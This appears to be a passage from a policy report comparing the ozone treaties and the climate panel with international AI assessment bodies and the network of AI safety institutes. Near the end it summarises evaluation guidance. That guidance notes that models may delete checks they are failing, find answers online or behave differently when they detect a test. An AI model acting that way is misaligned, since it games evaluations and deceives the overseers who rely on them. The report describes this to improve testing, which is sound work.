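The voting rule matters more as membership grows. Suppose, in a variation on the toy calculation from the opening section, that each party independently has an 80% chance of favouring a given cut. Among 20 parties, all of them favour it about 1% of the time, while at least two-thirds favour it about 91% of the time. Among 100 parties, the chance of unanimity falls to about one in five billion, but the chance of a two-thirds majority rises above 99.9%. Adding members therefore makes unanimity less likely but a qualified majority more likely,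 provided that most of the new members lean towards the change.

In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, without a vote. The voting clause probably still matters, because a government that holds out knows the others could go ahead without it. Such a government could leave the treaty, but only after four years of membership and with a year's notice, and it would then face the trade measures.

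### Penalties for outsiders and money for poorer countries

A ban that covered only some countries could have moved CFC production to the others. The Montreal Protocol therefore required its parties to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, starting in 1990. From 1993 they also refused products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country outside the treaty could avoid these bans by showing that it obeyed the treaty's limits.

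The trade penalty hurts an outsider more when members make up more of the world market. In an invented example, a country saves $30 million a year by staying out, and losing all its export markets for these goods would cost it $50 million. If the members account for a share $s$ of the market, staying out costs $50s$ million, so the country gains by joining once $s$ exceeds $30/50$, or 60%. The protocol had a similar threshold, since it could not take effect until at least 11 ratifying parties accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. The penalty was therefore strong from the first day. South Korea, which exported both cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992.

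China and India needed more persuasion. They had large home markets, expected their people to buy hundreds of millions of refrigerators, and pointed out that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage. At London in 1990, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching away from the banned chemicals, for example by refitting a refrigerator factory. Industrial countries contribute according to the United Nations scale of assessments. The fund started with $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined. Its executive committee has seven members from industrial countries and seven from developing countries, and neither group can outvote the other.

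The United States opposed the fund until a few weeks before the London meeting because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. Under the final text, the arrangement does not prejudge arrangements on other environmental issues. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. According to UNEP (2018), every country had ratified the ozone treaties. Developing countries had stopped nearly all their CFC production by 2010.

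### Why ozone took years and trade took decades

GATT took 47 years to gain binding rulings, the power it is now best known for. The ozone regime took two years to move from a convention without limits to its first cuts, and three more to agree on a complete phase-out. Its members were able to strengthen a weak arrangement much faster, though the comparison is a little unfair to GATT, whose tariff concessions were worth a great deal from the start.

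The rules for changing each treaty explain part of the difference. GATT's members could exempt themselves from new rules, and most did, so by the 1980s different members were bound by different rules. Under the ozone treaty, a minority could not keep the old limits after the others had tightened them. GATT's text also allowed some majority decisions, but members stopped using them. A voting rule probably affects bargaining only if governments believe others might use it.

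Both treaties gave countries a commercial reason to join. The ozone treaty tied the benefit to the current limits from the beginning. Under GATT, the benefit did not push existing members to accept stricter rules until the 1990s, when the great trading powers closed the old agreement and offered access only through the new one.

CFCs were also much easier to replace than trade protection. Makers of spray cans already had other propellants, and electronics companies found that water-based cleaning often worked as well. Refrigerators and car air conditioners were harder, because nobody was selling a good replacement on a large scale in 1987. Manufacturers had put little money into developing one while CFCs were cheap and legal, so the treaty helped create the market for it. By 1992, when governments moved the end date for CFCs forward to 1996, the main replacement was in commercial production.

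The small number of manufacturers also helped. At most a few dozen companies made CFCs, and the American company DuPont produced about a quarter of the world's supply. Large chemical companies could hope to sell the substitutes at a better price, and once they faced limits at home, they wanted their foreign competitors to face them too. DuPont opposed controls for years, then promised in March 1988 to stop making CFCs. Trade negotiators had no equivalent partner in industry. The first GATT deal alone contained 45,000 concessions, and almost every tariff protected producers who would notice its removal.

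New scientific findings also moved the ozone talks forward. Soon after the Montreal meeting, aircraft measurements linked the Antarctic ozone loss to chlorine from CFCs, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the populated northern latitudes. The adjustment clause let governments act on these findings within months, but without the findings they might have left the limits at 50%.

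Governments tried a similar two-step design for climate change, with a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. Kyoto had no trade penalty or clause for tightening targets by majority vote, and it dealt with fossil fuels, which have millions of users and had no cheap substitute at the time. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The 1985 convention therefore probably doesn't explain why the ozone treaties succeeded. The ozone protocol that followed it already contained the trade measures and the adjustment clause when governments signed it, and only its first limits were modest.

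## The climate panel and the AI panels modelled on it

Two UN bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to review climate science for governments, which signed the climate convention four years later. The IPCC does no research and can't require states to do anything, but governments have relied on its reports in negotiating every major climate agreement since. Three AI bodies have borrowed parts of its design since 2020.

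### What the panel replaced

The earlier international climate assessments came from scientists. In 1985 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and a non-governmental council of scientific unions held a conference in Villach, Austria, whose conclusions about future warming attracted wide notice. The next year the three organisers set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, each nominating two experts. Skodvin reports in *Origin and Design* that one observer unfavourably compared the six members to private consultants.

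The US Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because "it was not prepared by government officials". Other American agencies took the threat of climate change more seriously, UNEP was pressing the United States to act, and the Americans doubted that the advisory group could produce a balanced assessment. As a compromise, the United States recommended an "intergovernmental mechanism", meaning one whose members would be states. In May 1987 the WMO's Executive Council asked the organisation's head to arrange one with UNEP. The International Science Council describes the new body as under the direct control of representatives appointed by each nation.

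Skodvin thinks control was a likely motive for the Americans. In 1988 governments had no political forum for negotiating climate policy, so the panel would also host that discussion. The United States took the chair of the working group on responses to climate change, and reportedly used the position to argue that its domestic efforts were working and that further action was not urgent. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the panel's first chair, gave another reason for the design, arguing that developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had not taken part.

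According to the IPCC's *Report of the First Session* (1988), the panel first met in Geneva from 9 to 11 November 1988 and set up three working groups, on the science of climate change, its impacts and possible responses. About 30 governments attended. The panel started with little formal backing. WMO and UNEP had created it by their own decisions, so no parliament had to ratify anything, and members could choose whether to pay.

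### How a report gets written and approved

Each cycle takes five to seven years. It now produces one report on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, one on cutting emissions, and a synthesis of all three. The main steps are these:

1. Experts propose an outline, and the member governments agree on it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The elected scientists who run each working group choose among them, looking for expertise and a balance of regions. The authors are volunteers.
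3. The authors write a first draft for other experts to review and a second draft for experts and governments. The 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors, who dealt with about 78,000 comments.
4. The authors draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then go through it line by line, with authors in the room, until nobody objects to the wording.
5. The governments accept the long report behind the summary as a whole, without debating each line.

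Delegates can change how the summary words a finding, but the authors can reject a sentence that the chapters don't support. In Madrid in November 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pressed for weaker language on whether people were already changing the climate. Delegates tried many adjectives before agreeing on "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". In Berlin in 2014, governments removed from the summary figures showing emissions by country income group, which some developing countries thought would hurt them in treaty talks. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

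A government that has sat through two weeks of drafting and agreed to every sentence of the panel's text can't easily dismiss it at the next climate conference. But line-by-line approval also exposes the panel to the charge that politicians edit its science. Skodvin cites a view from Haas and Stevens that science has more potential influence the more independent it is of policy, which implies that such approval is a mistake. The panel has answered complaints about political influence with more detailed rules of procedure, which have slowed its work.

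### Voluntary money

IPCC (2025) gives a single total for contributions to the panel's trust fund from 1989 to 2009, CHF 83.7 million, or about CHF 4 million a year. Contributions in the earliest years were probably well below that average. IPCC (2026) gives CHF 3.8 million for 2025, which is less than the 1989–2009 average even before adjusting for inflation.

| | Early years | Now |
|---|---|---|
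| Governments | About 30 at the first session | 195 members |
| Secretariat | A handful of people at the WMO in Geneva | Roughly a dozen posts, judging by a staff bill of CHF 2.4 million |
| Yearly contributions | CHF 4.0 million on average, 1989–2009 | CHF 3.8 million in 2025 |
| Yearly spending | No separate figure for the first years | CHF 6.9 million in 2025 |

These sums leave out substantial contributions. WMO and UNEP pay for the two most senior posts, and governments such as France, China and Japan host the offices that support the working groups. Authors' employers in effect donate the authors' time. Most of the trust fund pays for people from poorer countries to attend meetings. At CHF 4,000 each, 120 journeys to one session of the full panel cost CHF 480,000.

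By mid-2025 the United States had provided CHF 53.4 million of the CHF 177.2 million in the fund's main accounts, about 30% and more than four times as much as any other contributor. Its payments had already been erratic, at about CHF 2 million in 2016, nothing in 2017 and CHF 1.4 million in 2024. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the IPCC, the climate convention and dozens of other bodies. The order includes a caveat, quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the withdrawal, that for UN entities withdrawing means ceasing to take part or to pay. The IPCC still counted 195 members in March.

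The panel had CHF 14.7 million in savings at the start of 2026. If contributions stay at CHF 3.8 million a year and spending follows the secretariat's normal projection (8.8, 9.8 and 7.6 million for 2026 to 2028), the balance will fall to 9.7 million at the end of 2026 and 3.7 million at the end of 2027, and will run out by the end of 2028, before the current cycle ends. The fund could last on its present income if the panel met only online from 2027 and stopped translating its reports, but these cuts would most hurt the members who already find it difficult to take part.

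The panel's financial outlook worsened during 2026. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* quoted its chair, Jim Skea, as saying after the March session that he had no "existential angst" about money. By the June climate talks the panel had received only 19% of its approved 2026 budget, according to the Pacific Islands News Association. In October Skea warned that contributions of CHF 3.5 million a year put the reports at risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse*. Some members of the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies also pay late, but unlike the climate panel's members, they are obliged to pay.

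### What grew and what did not

The panel has completed six full assessments and a series of special reports, and its membership has grown more than sixfold. It shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007, and the International Court of Justice relied mainly on its reports in a July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations.

The panel also took on a technical job that comes closer to rule-making than anything else it does. A task force, whose staff Japan pays for, writes the methods countries use to estimate their greenhouse gas emissions, from power stations to rice fields. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments must use these methods when they report. The panel's assessments also provide the figures for converting other gases into their carbon dioxide equivalent. Governments counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the first period of the Kyoto Protocol,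 and they count it as 28 under Paris because they adopted figures from a later assessment. A country therefore reports a third more carbon dioxide equivalent for the same methane emissions.

The panel still has no power over any state. It can't set a target, inspect a factory or check whether a government has applied its methods honestly. Countries must use the methods because a separate treaty requires it.

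### A quarrel about dates

For nearly three years, members have failed to agree on when to publish the next three reports. Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years, and the next review concludes at the UN climate summit in November 2028. The scientists who lead the working groups proposed finishing all three reports by September 2028. One of them told Reuters that members usually approve a timetable in "a matter of minutes", according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026).

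India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and several other countries want the reports on adaptation and on cutting emissions to wait until 2029. Some supporters of the earlier date accuse oil producers of stalling. That may well be part of it, but the case for more time has some merit. Kenya, which exports little oil, also wants a slower schedule, because scientists in poorer countries struggle to publish in time and to take leave for unpaid work. The earlier date would also achieve less than its supporters suggest. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan 2026), written for a network that often takes developing countries' side, points out that the technical phase of the review ends in June 2028. Even on the scientists' schedule, only the report on physical science, due in May, would be ready by then.

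The October 2026 session in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without agreement, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting. Members also failed to agree on a budget, because India and four others refused to discuss money before the work plan. Talks are due to resume online from 1 to 3 December, with four possible schedules to consider.

Those holding out have paid little into the fund. Between 1989 and mid-2025 it received CHF 300,000 from Russia and CHF 16,500 from Saudi Arabia, and it recorded nothing from India. One drawback of combining voluntary funding with consensus is that members who pay have no more say than those who don't. Under the panel's rules, however, the WMO's voting rules apply when members can't reach consensus on a matter of procedure, and a publication date looks like a matter of procedure. This power is close to dormant, like the majority voting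 that GATT's rules allowed but its members stopped using. Governments have a good reason not to use it, because the countries they outvoted in 2026 would take part in the line-by-line approval of the summaries in 2028.

Members have not managed to revise the rules either. They are supposed to review them every five years, but in March they postponed the review to unspecified future sessions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

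### The Global Partnership on AI

In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, explicitly modelled on the IPCC. The United States resisted, worried that such a body would lead to heavy regulation. In June 2020, 15 founding members, including the United States, launched it as the Global Partnership on AI, with the softer purpose of supporting research and practical projects on topics such as data governance and the future of work.

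It had no common fund even as large as the IPCC's. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, housed the secretariat in Paris. Host governments paid for centres of expertise in Montreal and Paris, and later Tokyo. Groups of outside experts wrote the reports, which carried a notice that they did not necessarily reflect members' views. Governments therefore had little reason to dispute the text or act on it.

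By 2023 the partnership had 29 members, but it had never produced a regular assessment of the whole field that officials awaited. In July 2024 its members agreed to merge it with the OECD's own work on AI, keeping the partnership's name and bringing its membership to 44 countries. China belongs to neither the partnership nor the OECD. The merger gave the partnership a permanent staff but took away its independence, since government delegates normally clear the OECD's reports before publication. The partnership is the oldest of the AI bodies modelled on the IPCC and has moved furthest from that model.

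### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, backed a narrower project, a report on the state of the science. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning, to chair it. The report's mandate is to summarise the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might reduce them, without recommending policies. An interim version came out in May 2024, six months after the summit, whereas the IPCC took 21 months from its first session to its first report.

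Britain provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report through its AI safety institute. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but they don't approve the text, and the experts who write it have full discretion over what it says. This looks more like the advisory group that the IPCC replaced than the IPCC, although a much broader set of countries has a seat. Governments did not endorse the findings of the second edition, and the report describes open disagreements among experts. Foxxe Labs' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that edition, therefore overstates the agreement when it calls the result a global scientific consensus. It counts 29 nations and more than 100 experts behind the report.

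The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The team added two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report. These updates are the project's main gain since its founding, and a body that needed 195 governments to approve each line could hardly have produced them. But the report has no legal basis of its own, and it depends on British funding, the chair's willingness to continue and the audience that the summits provide.

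### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a third body in August 2025. According to Fudan University's account, the founding resolution, 79/325, set up both a scientific panel to draw scattered research together and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments would discuss policy at meetings alternating between Geneva and New York. Both deal only with non-military AI, which excludes much of what worries governments about one another.

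The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The United Nations says they serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. The Secretary-General proposed them after an open call, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Governments thus choose the authors but don't approve the report. This is roughly the reverse of the climate panel's arrangement, where scientists pick the authors and governments approve the summary. The AI panel's cost is hard to establish, partly because existing UN offices supply the staff.

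Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. In July 2026, about five months after its members were appointed, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The IISD, a Canadian research institute that covers UN meetings, highlighted the report's warning that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, stressed the speed of development, the concentration of power and the persuasiveness of AI-made falsehoods, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The co-chairs more modestly described the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, including the many that have no AI industry, according to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded.

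The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and discussed the panel's findings in four groups of themes. It can't adopt binding rules. Four UN offices share its secretariat, and its next meeting is in New York in May 2027, when the panel's next annual report is due. So far the additions are mostly promises. At the report's launch, Guterres said he would soon propose ways to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI (United Nations, 2026).

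The UN has thus separated two jobs that the climate panel at first did together. Skodvin suggests that the climate panel's old working group on responses may have shielded the scientists from politics by giving political debate its own forum. The Dialogue could do the same for the AI panel. But officials who hear a presentation and then talk for two days will probably absorb less than officials who have argued over the text.

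The two AI reports also share a chair and much of their evidence, and they draw on a limited pool of experts. The Safety Report covers the risks of the most capable systems in more depth, while the UN panel has broader political backing, since most countries voted to appoint it. The United States opposed the UN panel but attended the Bletchley summit, so merging the two might lose more support than it gained.

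### Do assessments lead to stronger institutions?

Those who think the IPCC helped bring about climate treaties can point first to the order of events. The IPCC's first report came out in August 1990, the General Assembly launched treaty talks that December, and governments signed the climate convention in June 1992. The second report was complete by the end of 1995, and the Kyoto Protocol followed in 1997. Before the talks opened in 1991, governments had also rehearsed their positions in the panel's working group on responses. Jean Ripert, who chaired the talks, credited the panel's intergovernmental design with "educating many government bureaucrats about the problem", which made them readier to negotiate. The panel's later findings contributed to the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

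The case for answering no rests on what the treaties require. The panel's conclusions grew firmer, from a "discernible" human influence in 1995 to an "unequivocal" one in 2021, while the commitments became looser. Kyoto set binding targets for industrial countries, but under Paris each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. The commitments also did not always follow the findings. Governments agreed to negotiate the Kyoto targets in the spring of 1995, months before the delegates in Madrid settled on "discernible".

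An assessment can even help a government put off a decision, as the way the United States used the working group on responses suggests. The panel also gained no authority from the treaties. When the treaty talks began, the General Assembly gave them to a new committee, and the panel lost its role as a place to discuss policy.

The yes side is more convincing about how the talks began, but the no side is more convincing about what they achieved. Weak climate treaties don't show that the assessments failed, because fossil fuels are so hard to replace. But a new climate report also goes to a conference that decides by consensus, and the climate treaties have nothing like the ozone treaties' adjustment clause for turning findings into tighter limits.

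The AI panels do not even have such a conference to report to, because there is no AI treaty. If AI follows the climate pattern, good assessments could help start negotiations and give governments common definitions and measurements to write into a treaty. The IPCC never became an inspectorate, so it is no precedent for an AI panel becoming one. Any power to inspect developers or limit what they build would have to come from a separate agreement.

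## The network of AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes do their own testing, whereas the climate panel and the AI bodies modelled on it review research published by others. Institute staff get access to advanced models, sometimes before public release, and measure what the models can do and how they fail. Since November 2024 a network has linked such bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and some proposals for an international AI agency would build on it.

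The network has less formal backing than even the climate panel had in its first years. It has no treaty, no staff of its own and no right to examine AI models. In September 2026 the White House asked two American companies to withhold their newest models from Britain's institute until US authorities had checked them, and the network had no rule that Britain could invoke.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

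Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, around the AI summit at Bletchley Park. TIME reported that both governments wanted the technical capacity to judge the most advanced models themselves. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, by the following May, Japan and Singapore had institutes too, and the EU had an AI Office with a safety unit.

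The institutes first worked together in pairs. Britain's institute partnered with Inria, the French computing research institute, in February 2024. In April it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff, according to the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute. On paper, the April agreement went further than anything the whole network has adopted since, because it covered access to models.

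At the next summit, on 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to the network. They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network" and listed steps that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models "as appropriate", monitoring harms and safety incidents, and building tests together. The statement is very soft law by Abbott and Snidal's measures, which made it easy to sign about six months after Bletchley.

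Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not become members of the network, while Kenya, which had not signed, joined in September 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The final members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which has the strongest AI industry outside the United States, is not a member.

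The members launched the network in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after an election that would change the US government. The United States became the first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three starting topics: the risks of synthetic content (AI-made images, sound and text that can pass for real), the testing of large models, and risk assessment. The launch came with more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The network's mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes its members as "technical organisations", which suggests that they did not expect to act as regulators.

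### Law, staff and money

Neither founding text creates a legal obligation, so a member could leave by no longer attending. The network has no secretariat in the usual sense. American officials ran it as chair, and Britain has organised the work as coordinator since December 2025. Members pay no dues and have published no voting rule. They present their joint publications as consensus.

Member governments fund their own institutes, and they spend very different amounts. Britain allotted £240 million to its institute in 2025, and the annual budget is about £66 million, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr. Canada started its institute in 2024 with C$50 million for five years, or roughly £5 million a year. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and Australia announced A$29.9 million for its own in late 2025. The figures aren't quite comparable because,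 for example, the American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and can draw on that agency's staff. Still, Britain probably spends several times as much as most other members.

Britain's £66 million for its national institute is about what the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a working international inspectorate, cost its members around 2020. But the British government controls that money, and no other member of the network can count on it or direct how Britain uses it.

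The institutes depend on companies for access to unreleased models, which companies give the British institute voluntarily. Outsiders can't easily tell how complete that access is. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access as Google DeepMind had for its Gemini 3 model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU is a partial exception, because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models on the EU market to evaluate them. The EU's membership of the network does not extend that right to other members.

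### Three joint tests

The members' main practical work together has been a series of joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same model and compare results. They ran these tests mostly to learn why results differ between laboratories, and less to rank the models.

The British, American and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in time for the San Francisco meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, for general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and a tendency to invent details missing from a text it was given. Small differences in how each team set up a test made the results hard to reproduce.

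Singapore led the second exercise, in early 2025. The institutes gave two downloadable models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. People and another AI model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied with the language and the type of harm. A developer that had tested its safeguards only in English could easily have overestimated their strength in other languages.

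The third exercise, in mid-2025, moved on to agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. Few people had experience of testing agents, so the organisers treated the exercise as a trial of methods and put little weight on the scores.

Like the nuclear inspectors' trial at West Valley, these exercises showed how far measurements can go wrong. But the nuclear inspectors already had agreements that let them into reactors, while the AI institutes largely avoided the question of access by choosing public models.

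### New names and narrower purposes

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it towards risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime. In June the American Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards.

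In December 2025, members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the network's name too, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a "re-focus" that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

American officials have been more open about what they want from the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the agency's aims there as practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also promises to keep advocating for US interests in the network. All members of international bodies advocate for their own interests, but a body whose largest member wants it to counter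 a rival's influence will find it hard to admit that rival later.

The new name probably helped to keep the United States in the network. President Trump's officials disliked the word "safety", and the American institute hosted the San Diego meeting. If the name was changed for that reason, the decision was reasonable, since most of the leading developers are American. The drawback is that synthetic content and risk assessment, two of the three topics from San Francisco, have largely disappeared from the network's joint publications.

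The American institute changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Under both recent names it has done much of its testing outside the network. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that the institute and Scale AI developed to test how models handle requests that could serve good or harmful ends. Scale tried the questions on about 30 models and found that they often recognised such a request and answered it anyway. The company keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. This is good practice, but it limits how far other institutes can check the work.

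### What members agreed about testing

Members published their first common positions in February 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight of them. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it and adapt the model's settings to that purpose. They should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check the quality of their results even when short of resources, and report each test separately. Policymakers should be able to follow the main findings. Results should come with estimates of uncertainty, and tests should account for different languages and cultures.

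A competent researcher would accept all of this, which is partly why ten members could agree on it. Members left five harder questions open:

- whether every test should start from a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm;
- what to test first when money and staff are short;
- how much to publish when details could help someone misuse a model;
- how flexible a standard report form should be;
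- how to test a whole product, with its tools and filters, and not just the model inside it.

The question of how a model's score relates to harm matters most for any future inspectorate, because governments can't agree on what score should stop a release until they agree on the answer.

In July 2026 members of the network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is advice for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can grade automatically, usually with another AI model as the judge. Much of it covers ways to get a wrong score without noticing. A model may have seen the questions in training, find the answers online, or delete the checks it is failing. It may behave differently when the wording suggests a test, possibly without showing any sign. The same model may also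 have different capabilities when run by different cloud companies.

The most detailed advice concerns capability elicitation, the process of adjusting prompts and settings until a model performs at the level that the test is meant to measure. An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score will overstate the model's ability. Suppose that a model gets half the questions right on average, whatever the prompt, and the evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions. Each score has a standard error of

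$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07,$$

or 7 percentage points. If the 20 scores were independent, the best would be about 63% by luck alone. In practice they would be correlated, and the exaggeration smaller.

Members therefore recommend splitting the questions into three sets: two to five questions for first experiments, typically 70 to 80% for adjusting the prompts, and 20 to 30% that the evaluator doesn't look at until the final run. The smaller final set makes the score less precise. With 200 questions, the final set might have 50, and a score of 60% then has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, compared with 7 for the full 200. Members add that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each set matters more.

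The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) does not cover building new tests or interpreting results. It also leaves out agents, deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. Those tests are the most relevant to the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026, when agents broke into outside systems. There was some reason to leave them out, since new evaluators will probably start with automated tests and better guidance on agents already exists elsewhere. Members have also said that their next guidance will concentrate on agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

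Some members have tried to answer the open questions individually. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding the details of chemical, biological and cyber tests. France's advised evaluators with few resources to ask first which decision a result could change. These essays are useful, but the network has not adopted any of them as common guidance.

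### Britain loses early access and gets it back

The British institute tested two of Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, before their release in 2026. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that Britain had used this access to identify risks in advance. Another speaker in the same debate said that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to non-US citizens.

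The order came ten days after a White House executive order on advanced AI, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. The executive order provided for the US government to preview certain models before any "trusted partner", under a classified threshold. Developers' participation was formally voluntary.

In September the British institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that Anthropic had not given the institute its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The company had said that only a set of American organisations could use it. De Zoete added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Kelly (2026) covered the letter in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, as reports emerged that the problem went beyond one model.

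Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond.

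The only reason on record comes from an unnamed senior US official. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the official said the administration wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model because the developers are American. That policy is consistent with the British test of Astra if American testers had finished with it first.

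The reason makes some sense. A model that is good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever uses it first, and a government would like to repair its own systems before anyone else learns of the flaws. Britain has the same interest. By October, two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in its own systems. But that reason justifies a delay of days or weeks, and Britain had no promise about how long it would wait.

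The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. The next day Narayan confirmed in a speech that the institute would again see leading models before release, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. The Telegraph attributed the reversal to Narayan's lobbying, but he credited a recent summit with King Charles III. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was very confident of testing the latest generation.

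The two governments settled the matter between themselves, and the network played no visible part. It isn't obvious what the network could have done, because the Seoul text provides for sharing information about models only "as appropriate", and the US government had decided that sharing was not yet appropriate.

### Is the network gaining a mandate?

| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
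| Members | Nine countries and the EU | The same |
| Leadership | United States as chair | Britain as coordinator |
| Stated purpose | Advancing AI safety | The science of measuring and evaluating AI |
| Topics | Synthetic content, model testing, risk assessment | Automated tests, with agents next |
| Joint work completed | One pilot test | Three joint tests, eight principles, one best-practice document |
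| Powers over developers | None | None |

Over two years the network's output has grown, but its mandate has not. Its purpose has narrowed, and its members have given it no new powers. Before the launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that members should work towards consensus on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Members have instead agreed on how to run tests, and they have no common position on what a developer should do after a bad result.

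There is still a fair case that the network could grow into an agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early practice inspecting a few reactors helped it take on its role under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI institutes now have trained testers, shared software and some experience of why their results disagree, all of which a future treaty could draw on. The network has also survived a change of American government, several changes of name and a quarrel between its two most important members without losing a member.

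Even if the network never gains legal force, its methods could, as the IPCC's rules for counting emissions did under the Paris Agreement. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. If European regulators accepted the network's guidance as one way to meet that requirement, companies would have a reason to follow it.

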